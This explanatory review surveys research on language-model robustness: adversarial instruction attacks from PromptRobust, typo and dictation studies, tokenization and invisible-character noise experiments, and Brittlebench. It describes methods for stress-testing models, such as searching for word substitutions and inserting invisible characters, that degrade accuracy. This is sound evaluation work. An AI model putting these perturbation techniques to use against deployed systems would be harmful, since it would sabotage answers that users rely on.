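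$$\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{C}}\sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{D}}\mathcal{L}[f([P+\delta,\,x]);y]$$

The main difference from the earlier attacks is that a single edit to the prompt has to raise the total error over all the texts, whereas AdvGLUE edits each text separately.

To score an attack $A$, Zhu and colleagues use the performance drop rate:

$$\mathrm{PDR}=1-\frac{\sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{D}}\mathcal{M}[f([A(P),x]),y]}{\sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{D}}\mathcal{M}[f([P,x]),y]}$$

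In a classification task, $\mathcal{M}$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose a model classifies 180 of 200 film reviews correctly with the original instruction and 153 with a misspelled one. The drop rate is $1-153/180=0.15$. If the misspelled instruction had produced 189 correct answers, the rate would be −0.05. The drop rate can't exceed 1, but it has no lower limit.

The benchmark covers 13 datasets, including sentiment analysis, inference, translation and mathematics. For each dataset and model, Zhu and colleagues wrote instructions of four types. Some describe the task and others assign the model a role, and each kind comes with or without three solved examples. They attacked the three best instructions of each type in seven ways:

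- TextBugger and DeepWordBug, which mostly introduce misspellings;
- TextFooler and BERT-Attack, which replace words;
- a StressTest phrase such as "and true is true" at the end of the instruction;
- a random string of ten letters and digits, an adaptation of CheckList's distractions;
- instructions composed in six other languages and translated into English.

Applying seven attacks to three instructions of each of four types, across 13 datasets and five models, would produce 5,460 mutated instructions. Vicuna and Llama 2 both gave meaningless output on four of the datasets, and excluding those cases removes 672 instructions, leaving 4,788.

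This design produces far more answers than independent tests. On the film-review dataset, each model classified 872 sentences under each of 84 mutated instructions, giving 73,248 answers. But all 872 answers to one instruction depend on the same edit, so variation between edits can be measured only across the 84 instructions. That variation is large, with BERT-Attack's drop rate averaging 0.33 with a standard deviation of 0.34.

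### Two weak models behind the averages

Word replacement did the most damage on average, followed by translation and misspelling:

| Attack | Published average | Vicuna | Llama 2 | Mean of the other four models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Attack | 0.33 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.25 |
| TextFooler | 0.31 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.21 |
| Translation | 0.22 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.11 |
| TextBugger | 0.21 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.08 |
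| DeepWordBug | 0.17 | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.07 |
| Random string (CheckList) | 0.12 | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.03 |
| True statement (StressTest) | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.08 |

The last column is a simple mean for Flan-T5-large, UL2, ChatGPT and GPT-4. The published averages are lower than a simple mean of all six models would be, partly because they include Vicuna and Llama 2 on only nine of the 13 datasets.

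Without those two models, misspellings lower the score by 7% to 8% instead of about 20%. Word replacement still lowers it by more than a fifth. Zhu and colleagues give two figures for the average effect of word replacement, 39% in their introduction and 33% in their results. The 33% is BERT-Attack's average, but nothing in the results explains the 39%, so 31% to 33% is the safer range to cite.

Vicuna's high drop rates are hard to interpret because its accuracy was so low before any attack. With unaltered instructions, it classified only 21% of the film reviews correctly on a task with two possible answers, probably because it gave neither of the permitted labels most of the time. ChatGPT classified 93% correctly. Vicuna's drop rate on this dataset was 0.83 and ChatGPT's was 0.17. Starting from those accuracies, Vicuna would have lost about 18 percentage points and ChatGPT about 16. The true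 starting points were somewhat higher, since Zhu and colleagues attacked only the best instructions, but the example shows how a low starting score can inflate the drop rate.

The average drop rate was lower for instructions with solved examples (0.21) than for those without (0.33 to 0.34), perhaps because the examples still show the model what to do when the instruction is damaged.

### Why GPT-4's 0.08 is not a worst case

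GPT-4 and UL2, an open model from Google with 20 billion parameters, share the lowest average drop rate, 0.08. The UL2 result is stronger because Zhu and colleagues attacked that model directly. They considered a search against GPT-4 too expensive, so they tested GPT-4 on the instructions that had lowered ChatGPT's performance the most.

Their own experiments show that an attack can lose much of its effect in such a transfer. BERT-Attack had an average drop rate of 0.34 on ChatGPT when it searched against ChatGPT itself, but only 0.18 with instructions selected for their effect on Flan-T5-large and 0.06 with those selected on Vicuna. Instructions selected on ChatGPT had average drop rates of 0.05 on Flan-T5-large and 0.08 on UL2. Some transferred attacks even raised scores. BERT-Attack's instructions for Flan-T5-large had an average drop rate of −1.39 on Vicuna, which means that Vicuna's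 score more than doubled on average. A direct search against GPT-4 would therefore probably have found a larger drop than 0.08.

The drop in GPT-4's score also varied widely by attack. Transferred misspellings lowered the score by only 2% to 3%, while TextFooler's replacements lowered it by 18% and BERT-Attack's by 27%. Some of these replacements changed the task. In one mathematics instruction, TextFooler turned "calculate the answer" into "calculate the address". In another, for film reviews, an attack changed an instruction to choose between positive and negative into one to "pause between" them, and human judges rejected the result.

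Zhu and colleagues also combined mutated instructions with AdvGLUE's altered samples. GPT-4's average accuracy was 81.5% with neither altered and 66.9% with only the samples altered. Also altering the instructions lowered it to 64.3% with DeepWordBug's misspellings and 10.7% with TextFooler's edits. On film reviews, BERT-Attack's instruction reduced accuracy to zero. Random guessing between "positive" and "negative" would score about 50%, so GPT-4 must have been giving other answers or consistently reversing the labels. The zero score is weak evidence of how robust GPT-4 is unless the edited instruction still asked for the same labels.

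### Fixed texts or fresh mutations

AdvGLUE is a fixed dataset, whereas PromptRobust's method generates new mutations for each model. PromptRobust becomes a fixed dataset too when someone reuses its published instructions, as happened with GPT-4.

Fixed datasets have an advantage in validity because five people can check an example once and the check holds for every later test. Fresh mutations need checking each time, particularly if a search selected them.

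Testing a model on a fixed dataset also takes far fewer queries than searching for adversarial instructions. AdvGLUE's test set requires 4,978 queries. Zhu and colleagues report that finding one adversarial instruction takes about 100 passes through the dataset on average. At the 200 samples per task they used for ChatGPT on the GLUE tasks, a single mutated instruction takes about 20,000 queries.

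Any published test material can end up in a model's training data, a problem called contamination. Wang and colleagues kept about 90% of AdvGLUE hidden and asked developers to submit their models for testing. However, they made the altered texts from GLUE's public development data. A model that has memorised an original and its label may recognise the altered version and give the right answer without understanding it. New questions would solve this problem, but fresh mutations of a well-known benchmark don't.

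The strongest argument for fresh mutations is that they can target the model under test. A fixed dataset reflects the weaknesses of the surrogate models used to build it, so a later model may do well on it only because it has different weaknesses. Fresh mutations make models harder to compare, however, because a difference in scores may reflect how well the search worked on each model. A sensible compromise would be to compare models on a fixed, human-checked set and then run a separate search against each one.

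### Later results on both benchmarks

Liu, Cong and colleagues (2023) combined PromptRobust's instructions with AdvGLUE's samples in *Robustness Over Time* to test successive versions of OpenAI's GPT models, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. The study, which they have since extended to models as recent as GPT-4o and Qwen 3, found no consistent improvement from one version to the next.

One version of GPT-3.5 shows how a general decline in performance can look like sensitivity to mutated prompts. Its accuracy on unaltered film reviews was 18.9%, compared with 87.4% and 74.2% for the other two versions. With mutated instructions, it fell to 3.8%, a drop rate of 0.80. Liu and colleagues found that this version often ignored the required answer format, so a large part of the problem was already present with the original instructions.

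GPT-4 was far steadier when it also received solved examples. On MNLI, mutating the instructions changed the accuracy of four versions from 87.1% to 87.7%, 83.7% to 82.7%, 85.9% to 85.0%, and 68.5% to 65.2%. The last version had the largest drop rate, about 0.05, but it was clearly the worst mainly because its accuracy was already low with clean instructions.

Liu and colleagues argue against using the drop rate alone. A model that falls from 50% to 46% has a drop rate of 0.08, while one that falls from 90% to 81% has a drop rate of 0.10, but the second is still far more useful after the mutation. Reporting accuracy before and after the mutation avoids this problem.

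In the more recent *Are All Prompt Components Value-Neutral?*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) divided prompts into the directive (the sentence that states the task), the model's role, additional information, the output format and examples. They mutated one part at a time by inserting symbols, replacing or deleting words, rewriting sentences or removing the whole part. They tested models including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 on medical questions, medical translation, password strength and programming.

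Zheng and colleagues conclude that the directive and the additional information are the most fragile parts, and the role and output format the least. Their reported attack success rates look alarming, often above 50%, but so do those of a control group in which they left all the meaningful parts alone. Averaged over the four tasks, inserting symbols such as "@" and "#" gave these success rates:

| Part mutated | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 |
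|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 52.4% | 53.0% |
| Directive | 60.4% | 58.0% |
| Additional information | 52.9% | 53.5% |
| Examples | 49.6% | 51.3% |
| Role | 51.4% | 49.2% |
| Output format | 50.7% | 50.6% |

Judging by the control rates, about half of these "successes" are probably questions the models would have got wrong anyway. Only the directive stands out from the control, by 8 percentage points for GPT-4o and 5 for Claude 3.7. The additional information is no more fragile than the control under this kind of mutation. Removing the directive altogether had a much larger effect, with success rates of 99% to 100% in translation, but these are hardly model failures, since the prompt no longer contained an instruction to translate.

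The headline figures are higher still because Zheng and colleagues keep only the 20% of mutated prompts whose perplexity rose most. Most validity filters reject such prompts. With this selection, GPT-4o's success rate for symbols in the directive rises to 67.4%, but the control's rises to 62.6%, so the gap shrinks from 8 points to about 5.

The same study includes PromptRobust as a baseline. On each of the four tasks, PromptRobust's average success rate against GPT-4o was lower than every unfiltered control rate for that model. The two procedures may not be exactly comparable, but these figures provide no evidence that PromptRobust's attacks harmed GPT-4o's performance. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 are well behind current models, so the large drops of 2021 and 2023 are best treated as historical results.

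## Random typing errors: how damage grows, and the role of tokenization

Hu and colleagues measured how much ordinary typos hurt performance, which a search for the worst edit doesn't show. They used HIVE, a set of mutation operators that imitate typing and dictation. They ran five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on six benchmarks, repeated everything with five random seeds, and scored about 550,000 answers. They compared each mutated question with its own clean version, so differences in difficulty between questions cancel out.

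Three of the benchmarks contain school arithmetic: GSM8K, GSM-Symbolic (GSM8K problems with new names and numbers) and GSM1k (newly written problems in the same style). HumanEval asks for short Python programs. MMLU-Pro, a harder relative of MMLU, and TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, are multiple choice. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points on five of the six, and the average performance drop rate over all six:

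| Typing error | GSM8K | GSM1k | MMLU-Pro | TruthfulQA | HumanEval | Drop rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random letter instead of the right one | −5.1 | −2.2 | −1.8 | −4.8 | −2.5 | 5.9% |
| Neighbouring key instead of the right one | −4.2 | −2.7 | −1.4 | −4.1 | −1.5 | 5.0% |
| Two letters swapped | −1.9 | −1.1 | −1.3 | −2.8 | −1.1 | 2.8% |
| Neighbouring key as well as the right one | −1.3 | +0.4 | −1.4 | −3.0 | −1.3 | 2.1% |
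| Doubled letter | −0.6 | 0.0 | −0.7 | −1.3 | −2.0 | 1.4% |
| Missing space | −1.0 | +0.3 | −0.7 | −1.3 | +0.3 | 0.9% |

Of the six types of error, only the two most harmful remove a letter from the word. Typing a neighbouring key does slightly less harm than typing a random letter. The difference is about half a percentage point and is statistically detectable.

Part of the damage on GSM8K may come from typos disrupting questions that the models had memorised. Averaged over the six errors, the loss is 2.4 points on GSM8K, 1.8 on GSM-Symbolic and 0.9 on GSM1k. Hu and colleagues argue that memorisation isn't the main cause of the harm, but the figures they cite come from dictated input, where the loss shrinks proportionally much less (from 9.0 points on GSM8K to 7.1 on GSM1k). The keyboard losses are small compared with the variation between models and seeds, so the evidence only suggests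 that memorisation matters more for typos than for dictation.

### A flat start, then a steep fall

Hu and colleagues tested how damage grows by varying the share of misspelled words and the number of edits per word, using two of the models and three of the benchmarks. Accuracy stayed flat until about 12% of the words contained an error, then fell steeply. When every word was misspelled, the losses on GSM8K reached 30.5 and 39.7 points, probably for the two operators that replace letters.

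Errors did more harm when they were concentrated in fewer words. Three edits in each of 20% of the words did about twice as much harm as one edit in each of 50%. In a 100-word question, that is 60 edits against 50, so the number of edits can't explain the difference. A reader can usually guess a word with one wrong letter but may not be able to guess a word with three.

Context could also explain the flat start. Suppose a model can work out any damaged word as long as one particular neighbouring word is intact. If typos hit a share $s$ of the words at random, the chance that a given word and its neighbour are both damaged is

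$$s\times s=s^2$$

If a model repairs a misspelled word using one neighbour, the repair fails when both words contain typos. The chance of this is 1.4% when 12% of the words contain typos and 25% when half do. Real models surely use more than one neighbour, but if repair depends on undamaged context, failures will rise slowly at first and then faster as typos increase.

The 12% threshold isn't universal. Zhao and colleagues tested 18 open models in 12 languages with their typo generator, MULTYPO. At one typo per ten words, instruction-tuned models lost between 3.7% and 9.9% of their average score, depending on their family and size. Some of the models had only a billion parameters, and models handle several of the languages less well than English. In English alone, the Gemma models gained 2.0% at this typo rate, while the OLMo models lost 3.0% and the Qwen models lost 5.6%.

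Korean letters, called jamo, combine into syllable blocks, each of which Unicode can store as one character. A single missed keystroke can turn 감 into 가, another ordinary syllable, or leave loose letters between the blocks. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, added such errors to 35,030 multiple-choice exam questions. Here too, the accuracy of all four models fell steadily as the share of affected syllables rose from 5% to 25%, with losses of up to 10 points.

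The two curves may be more alike than they look. If words have three syllables, corrupting 5% of the syllables damages about 14% of the words, and corrupting 25% damages about 58%. The lightest Korean setting would then start roughly where the flat part of the HIVE curve ends. In both studies, missing spaces did very little harm. In Korean, accuracy stayed close to its original level even with a quarter of the spaces removed.

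Zhuo and colleagues tested heavier damage, making four edits in every word they selected. Qwen3-30B, an open model from Alibaba, solved 94.1% of the clean GSM8K problems. Its accuracy fell to 48.2% with 30% of the eligible words damaged, 12.2% with 70% damaged, and 1.1% with all of them damaged. When they used only one of the four kinds of edit, accuracy never fell by more than 40%, even with every eligible word damaged. Deleting letters hurt most and inserting them hurt least, which fits HIVE's ranking.

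### Languages, model size and training

MULTYPO's results vary greatly by task. Light typos barely affect performance at judging whether one sentence follows from another, but multi-step arithmetic is much more sensitive. On MGSM, a multilingual version of GSM8K, the Qwen models' accuracy fell from about 40% to about 27% at the highest typo rate, 70%. Zhao and colleagues also tested Qwen3 models on competition mathematics, where accuracy generally fell too. That test has only 60 problems per language, so each problem accounts for 1.7 percentage points of accuracy.

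Languages differ as well. The table shows the share of the original score lost at a 10% typo rate, averaged over all tasks available in each language:

| Language | Gemma | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | −2.0% (a gain) | 5.6% | 3.0% |
| French | 2.8% | 3.3% | 6.3% |
| German | 1.5% | 4.0% | 6.4% |
| Greek | −0.2% (a gain) | 6.5% | 5.1% |
| Russian | 11.9% | 4.7% | 15.8% |
| Arabic | 9.7% | 5.5% | 6.9% |
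| Hindi | 9.4% | 10.0% | 8.6% |
| Bengali | 10.6% | 17.5% | 5.9% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that English is consistently among the most robust languages. That is true of Gemma and OLMo, but Qwen lost less in French, German, Russian and Arabic than in English. OLMo probably lost little in Bengali because its starting score was only 20.3. Because the benchmarks don't all cover the same languages, small differences between rows may come from the tasks. The broader pattern, that models usually lose more in Hindi and Bengali than in French and German, is more convincing.

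Larger models tend to lose less, but not always. At the 10% typo rate, the loss fell from 9.9% for the smallest Gemma model to 3.7% for the largest, and from 9.5% to 4.3% for OLMo. Qwen's losses showed no trend with size (5.7%, 8.2% and 5.7%). Size helped Qwen3 more clearly under the heavier damage used by Zhuo and colleagues. With 30% of the words damaged, the 0.6-billion-parameter model lost 71% of its score and the 32-billion-parameter model lost 35%.

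Lee and Lee conclude that larger size does not protect models from Korean typos, based partly on a 7.8-billion-parameter model losing more points than a 2.4-billion-parameter model from the same family when letters were out of order. Comparing the percentage of its score that each model lost would give stronger evidence, because a larger model usually starts with a higher score and so has more points to lose.

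The same problem affects the evidence on instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests. Tuned models scored higher than their base versions on clean text but often lost at least as many points to typos. Gemma's tuned models, for example, fell from about 48 to 33 on MGSM at a 40% typo rate. Tuning therefore doesn't remove the weakness, but these results don't show that it makes models more fragile, because an equal loss in points is a smaller share of a higher score.

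In Zhao and colleagues' tests, adding solved examples to the prompt didn't help against typos. The gap between scores on clean and misspelled questions stayed nearly the same with zero, one, three or five examples, although Gemma's and Qwen's overall scores rose up to the third example. Solved examples did seem to help in PromptRobust, but its attacks damaged the instruction. Zhao and colleagues damaged the question, and examples can't supply a fact that the misspelled question no longer conveys.

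How realistic the typos are also affects the results, though not consistently. In most of the languages tested, people judged MULTYPO's typos more natural than random ones. In English, they accepted an average of 10 of 15 sentences with MULTYPO's typos, compared with 4.8 for random typos. At a 70% typo rate, a mid-sized Gemma model scored 38.8% on MGSM with MULTYPO's typos and only 12.0% with random ones. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this is because models have seen realistic typos in training. However, errors taken from Wikipedia's edit history lowered the score to 16.4%, so real mistakes may be more harmful than MULTYPO's imitation of them. The Wikipedia set also includes words replaced by others with a different meaning, which could account for some of the gap.

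### Typing compared with dictation

HIVE includes simulated dictation of the same questions. A language model rewrote each question as a transcript of either casual speech, with hesitations and false starts, or a prepared talk. Other operators imitate dictation software that tidies or shortens what the speaker said. The test used no audio, so the results don't cover words that a speech recogniser would mishear.

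Dictation had an average drop rate of 9.7% over six spoken versions, compared with 3.0% for keyboard errors. The rate was 7.4% for casual speech and 4.1% for prepared speech. Shortening the transcript produced by far the highest rate, 24.1%, but a language-model judge found that only 73% of the shortened questions kept their original meaning. For the questions that did, the drop rate was 14.9%.

Dictated questions lowered scores more than mistyped ones only when the model had to write its own answer. In arithmetic and programming, the difference was 6 to 7 points, and it appeared for every model on all four of those benchmarks. There was no reliable difference on the multiple-choice tests.

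Hu and colleagues read 20 arithmetic problems that Llama 3.1 8B had solved in writing but failed in casual speech. None of the failures was a calculation error. In 11 of them, the model had attached a fact to the wrong thing or dropped it. One question states that a DVD can be played 1,000 times before it breaks, and asks how many more plays are left in two DVDs already played 356 and 135 times. From the written version, the model calculated

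$$(1000-356)+(1000-135)=1509$$

Given the spoken version, the model took 1,000 as the limit for both DVDs together and answered $1000-(356+135)=509$. All the numbers were intact, but a run-on sentence had made it unclear what the limit applied to. Typos in single words rarely create this kind of ambiguity, which may be why they do less damage.

### Broken tokens or missing letters?

Hu and colleagues attribute both kinds of damage to the loss of the question's original tokens; in their account, adding new tokens does little harm. Across 18 operators, the share of original tokens that survive the edit correlates with the change in accuracy at $r=0.79$, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. The share of new tokens correlates much more weakly, at −0.28.

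Squaring the correlation gives 0.62, so token survival statistically accounts for about 62% of the variation between operators. This doesn't establish that losing tokens causes the damage. The shortened transcripts kept only 52.1% of the original tokens, but they also rearranged the question and sometimes left out information. Swapping words for others that sound the same kept 99.0% of the tokens, mainly because the operator changed at most three words. Token survival may therefore partly measure how much of the question changed.

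There are also exceptions. Adding hesitations such as "um" kept 94.7% of the tokens but lowered accuracy by 2.6 points, and putting the question before the facts kept 95.7% but lowered it by 1.8 points.

HIVE's results suggest that letters matter as well as tokens. When edits changed 15.7% of the characters, replacing letters reduced performance by 23.8 points, while swapping or doubling them reduced it by 2.4. Neither "dovtor" nor "doctro" maps to the single token for "doctor", but "doctro" still contains all the letters needed to recover the word.

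Separating these causes requires changing the tokens without changing the text. Zhuo and colleagues did this by bypassing the normal tokenizer. In one test, they gave the model clean GSM8K problems with every character as its own token. In another, they split each word at a random point and tokenized the two parts separately.

| Model | Normal tokens | One token per character | Random splits |
|---|---|---|---|
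| Qwen3-30B | 94.1% | 91.4% | 93.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.6% | 88.3% | 93.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 93.2% | 86.8% | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.8% | 69.6% | – |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.9% | 24.0% | – |

The two largest models lose only a few points when every word is broken up. None of the original multi-letter tokens remain in the middle column, so losing those tokens can't be what makes these models fail on heavily misspelled text. Small models lose much more, with the smallest losing more than half its score.

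Noise between the letters did far more harm. Llama 3.1 70B solved 88.3% of the problems from single-character tokens without noise, but 10.0% with one invisible character after every visible one. Qwen3-30B scored 43.4% with one invisible character after each visible one and 2.6% with three. (The study's text gives 57.5% for a setting with three, but its table lists that score for the reasoning version of the model with one.) Noise did more harm when the inserted characters varied. Qwen3-30B scored 67.1% when they were all the same and about 2% when they came from the full set of 256.

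The clearest evidence that tokenization can cause failures comes from inserting a visible letter. Zhuo and colleagues put a capital "A" after every character, which turns "doctor" into "dAoAcAtAoArA". Accuracy fell to 3.2%, lower than with two A's after every character, even though that adds twice as much noise. The tokenizer had often merged a single "A" with the letter beside it, so the model received tokens that mixed signal and noise. The anomaly disappeared when the researchers forced every character of the same text into its own token, so tokenization must have caused it.

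Missing letters are a separate cause of damage. Shuffling the letters of every eligible word leaves few of the original tokens intact but keeps every letter. Qwen3-30B solved 40.7% of the shuffled problems, compared with 1.1% when every eligible word had four typos. DeepSeek-Reasoner, a model trained to reason before answering, solved 90.4% of the shuffled problems and 16.0% of those with typos. Many people would struggle to read the shuffled version. Zhuo and colleagues attribute the models' tolerance of shuffling to the way they encode position, which places nearby letters close together, but they didn't test that explanation.

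*Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* shows that unusual tokens can hurt performance. It compares misspelled prompts with prompts whose text is unchanged but split into different valid tokens. On HumanEval, OLMo 2 7B solved fewer problems with the re-split text than with typos, whether it had one attempt or many. Model size may be a factor, since OLMo 2 7B is much smaller than Qwen3-30B and it was also small models that struggled with single-character tokens. Programming prompts may also be more sensitive, and there is no natural way to match an amount of re-splitting to an amount of typos. Still, the result means that Qwen3-30B's small losses on arithmetic don't carry over to every model and task.

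### What extra reasoning can repair

Some models can write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Hu and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B with this "thinking" mode on and off, using the same 164 GSM8K problems. Thinking raised clean accuracy from 78.7% to 88.4%, so they measured each loss against the clean score in the same mode:

| Edit | Points lost without thinking | Points lost with thinking |
|---|---|---|
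| Random letter | 7.3 | No measurable loss |
| Neighbouring key | 6.8 | 1.8 |
| Added hesitations | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| Casual speech | 6.4 | 5.5 |
| Prepared speech | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| Shortened transcript | 27.0 | 33.5 |

Thinking removed most of the damage from typos but little of that from speech. A loss of 7.3 points is only 12 of the 164 problems, and some answers change between identical runs, so the ordering is more informative than the exact numbers.

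Hu and colleagues say that thinking repairs edits that leave the original tokens in place. That doesn't fit the first row well, because replacing a letter usually destroys the word's token. It seems more likely that thinking helps when the remaining letters and context are enough to identify the word. Thinking cannot recover a fact that a shortened transcript has dropped.

Thinking recovers much less accuracy when the damage is heavier. With four typos in each of 30% of the eligible words, thinking raised Qwen3-30B's accuracy from 48.2% to 61.6%. With every eligible word damaged this way, it raised accuracy only from 1.1% to 2.7%. When the letters of every word were shuffled, thinking even lowered the accuracy of the much larger Qwen3-235B, from 71.6% to 58.0%.

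Reasoning may help because it lets the model first write out a clean copy of the question. Zhuo and colleagues found that Qwen3-30B wrote out a copy, correct or not, in 67.3% of its answers to problems with one invisible character after each visible one. It solved 49.6% of the problems it copied and 33% of the others. But the model may find it easier to copy the problems that it can also solve.

Telling the model to clean the text is a better test. An instruction to remove the invisible characters raised accuracy from 43.4% to 66.0%, and a worked example raised it to 78.8%. The instruction also revealed that the text contained invisible noise, and that information alone could have helped. For typos, asking for a clean copy made hardly any difference. With 30% of the words damaged, accuracy was 48.7% when the researchers required a clean copy and 47.6% when they forbade one.

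Correcting the text beforehand can introduce new errors. Lee and Lee tried a Korean grammar corrector, which fixed some simple errors but missed typos that formed valid syllables. In one badly damaged question, it changed "accounting information" to "information", producing a fluent question about something else. Hu and colleagues instead trained Llama 3.1 8B to answer the spoken versions as it answered the clean text. The stronger setting narrowed the gap between the two scores, mostly because accuracy on clean text fell from 60.9% to 58.0%.

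### Inside the model

For every token, each layer of a model produces a hidden state, which is a long list of numbers that the next layer uses. Researchers can compare the hidden states for clean and misspelled text to see where they begin to differ.

In *Emergent retokenization symmetry*, both typos and splitting words into different tokens shifted OLMo 2's hidden states. These shifts shrank during training in all the layers examined except the last. The model apparently learns to represent different spellings and splits of a word more similarly, though never identically.

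Lee and Lee asked whether a typo simply pushes the model into the state it is in when it doesn't know an answer. They calculated the average hidden state $\mu$ for several groups of questions and compared two directions:

$$d_{\text{wrong}}=\mu_{\text{wrong}}-\mu_{\text{correct}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad d_{\text{typo}}=\mu_{\text{typo}}-\mu_{\text{correct}}$$

The first two averages in $d_{\text{wrong}}$ come from clean questions that the model got wrong or right, and $\mu_{\text{typo}}$ comes from misspelled ones. The misspelled questions moved in a direction of their own, whether or not the model answered them correctly. A simple classifier trained on the hidden states could also detect kinds of typo that it had not seen in training. Its average AUC was between 0.905 and 0.943, depending on the model. (AUC is the probability that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen misspelled question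 above a clean one, so guessing gives 0.5.)

This shows that the hidden states contain information about the typo, but not that the shift causes wrong answers. The hidden states also shift on questions the model answers correctly, which suggests that the shift alone isn't enough to cause an error. Lee and Lee still found a use for the detector. They triggered step-by-step reasoning only when a question seemed to contain typos, which kept much of the benefit of reasoning with much less computation.

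Earlier research had found that a classifier can often tell from a model's hidden states whether a statement is true. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works on altered statements, using ten models with up to 70 billion parameters. They added typos and punctuation noise to true and false statements, changed their word order or translated them. For Llama 3.1 8B, the AUC was at least 0.96 on a set of simple clean statements, and it fell as typos and other noise made the text more unusual.

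The researchers retrained the classifier on each altered version, so the decline means that true and false statements became harder to separate, not just that the classifier was applied to unfamiliar text. The decline was about as fast for exam questions the model could answer as for the full set.

The experiment doesn't show that typos cause wrong answers by damaging the model's knowledge. "Could answer" refers to the original questions, so we don't know whether the model still answered the misspelled versions correctly. Unfamiliar text could also lower both the classifier's AUC and the model's accuracy without one causing the other. But unfamiliarity doesn't fully explain the results, because translation made true and false statements harder to separate without making the text measurably more unusual to the model.

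Attention heads let a model draw information from earlier tokens, and researchers can measure how much weight each head gives to each token. Hu and colleagues found that casual speech raised the share of attention going to hesitations about sixfold, from 0.29% to 1.74%. Deleting the hesitations from the transcript recovered none of the lost accuracy (the drop rate was 7.6% without them and 7.4% with them), so they weren't what made the transcripts hard, despite the extra attention they received. Hesitations can still do harm, since adding them to clean questions lowered accuracy.

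Zhuo and colleagues' attention maps also require caution. With three invisible characters after every visible one, some heads in Qwen3-14B attended mostly to the visible characters, which the researchers take as a sign that the model filters out noise. But the model solved only 0.3% of the GSM8K problems in this setting, so whatever those heads do isn't enough for it to understand the questions.

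A correlation between an internal measurement and accuracy can show where to look for a cause and can help detect damaged input. To show that a component matters, researchers have to change it and see whether the output changes. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) did both kinds of study in *How Perturbations Propagate*, using GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 models with at most about 1.5 billion parameters. They applied six kinds of edit to 300 Wikipedia passages.

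The measurements often ranked the edits differently. With GPT-2 and an edit rate of 30%, keyboard typos changed the generated text more than random token replacements did (0.80 against 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1). But the token replacements made the model's predictions worse, with an average loss (the logarithm of perplexity) of 8.57 against 7.19 for typos and 3.92 for clean text. The two edit rates aren't equivalent, because the typo rate counts characters and the replacement rate counts tokens. Replacing 30% of characters damages about 83% of five-letter words.

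Typos produced some of the least similar hidden states, but part of the apparent difference comes from misalignment, because typos also change how many tokens a word takes up. If "doctor" is one token and "doctro" is two, every later word moves one place, and the comparison matches "sees" in the clean text with the second half of "doctro".

To intervene, Chan and colleagues used activation patching. They ran GPT-2 on an edited passage but replaced the output of one attention head with its output from the clean run. If $O$ is the loss, the share of the damage that this repairs is

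$$\frac{O_{\text{patched}}-O_{\text{edited}}}{O_{\text{clean}}-O_{\text{edited}}}$$

Suppose the loss is 3.9 on the clean passage and 8.6 on the edited one, and patching a head lowers it to 8.1. The repair is then $0.5/4.7$, or about 11%.

Heads that tend to copy the tokens they attend to repaired more of the damage. The rank correlation was 0.74 for replaced tokens and 0.60 for shuffled ones, and an association remained after the researchers controlled for each head's layer and overall strength. The patching shows that a head's output affects the loss, but the link to copying is a correlation across heads. The researchers note that the heads that copy most may be more influential in general.

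This patching does not apply directly to typos. It requires the clean and edited passages to line up token by token, so Chan and colleagues could use it only for edits that keep the token count the same.

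## Mutation compared with paraphrasing, padding and added context

A loss of five points to typos is hard to interpret on its own, because the same model might lose just as much when someone politely rewords the question. Brittlebench allows a direct comparison. Romanou and colleagues apply 15 edits to the same questions, and their October 2026 revision sorts these edits into four families:

- Word-level manipulation (six edits): typos, deleted function words, merged words, split words, spaces around punctuation, and runs of extra spaces.
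- Padding (three edits): five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the prompt.
- Added context (three edits): a persona, an emotional phrase or an explanatory paraphrase on top of the original question.
- Paraphrase (three edits): GPT-4o rewrites the question by changing its words, its sentence structure, or whatever it likes.

Despite its name, the first family consists mostly of string-level mutations. Deleting function words is the only one that acts on whole words, and swapping in synonyms counts as paraphrase.

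The default settings are fairly severe. Each word has a 50% chance of getting typos, so about 9 of the 18 words in the doctor prompt would be misspelled. In experiments by Hu and colleagues, accuracy began to fall when only about 12% of the words contained an error.

The main results are averages over six multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU, TruthfulQA, ARC (school science), GPQA (graduate-level science), MathQA (mathematical word problems) and LogiQA (logic puzzles). The models are Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and six open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters.

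### Which edits cost the most

The table shows the accuracy on the original questions and the largest loss within each family, in percentage points, when the prompt contains no solved examples:

| Model | Original accuracy | Word-level manipulation | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5 | 74.0% | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
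| Qwen3 32B | 81.5% | 7.54 | 5.41 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3 8B | 78.5% | 8.50 | 16.47 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3 4B | 75.7% | 9.27 | 7.17 | 0.79 | 1.18 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | 7.49 | 6.65 | 1.88 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.7% | 7.08 | 10.51 | 5.31 | None |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 | None |

Word-level manipulation lowered the scores of both commercial models the most, through runs of spaces for Claude Opus 4.5 and typos for GPT-5. Paraphrasing barely lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score and raised the scores of both Llama 3.1 models by about two to three points.

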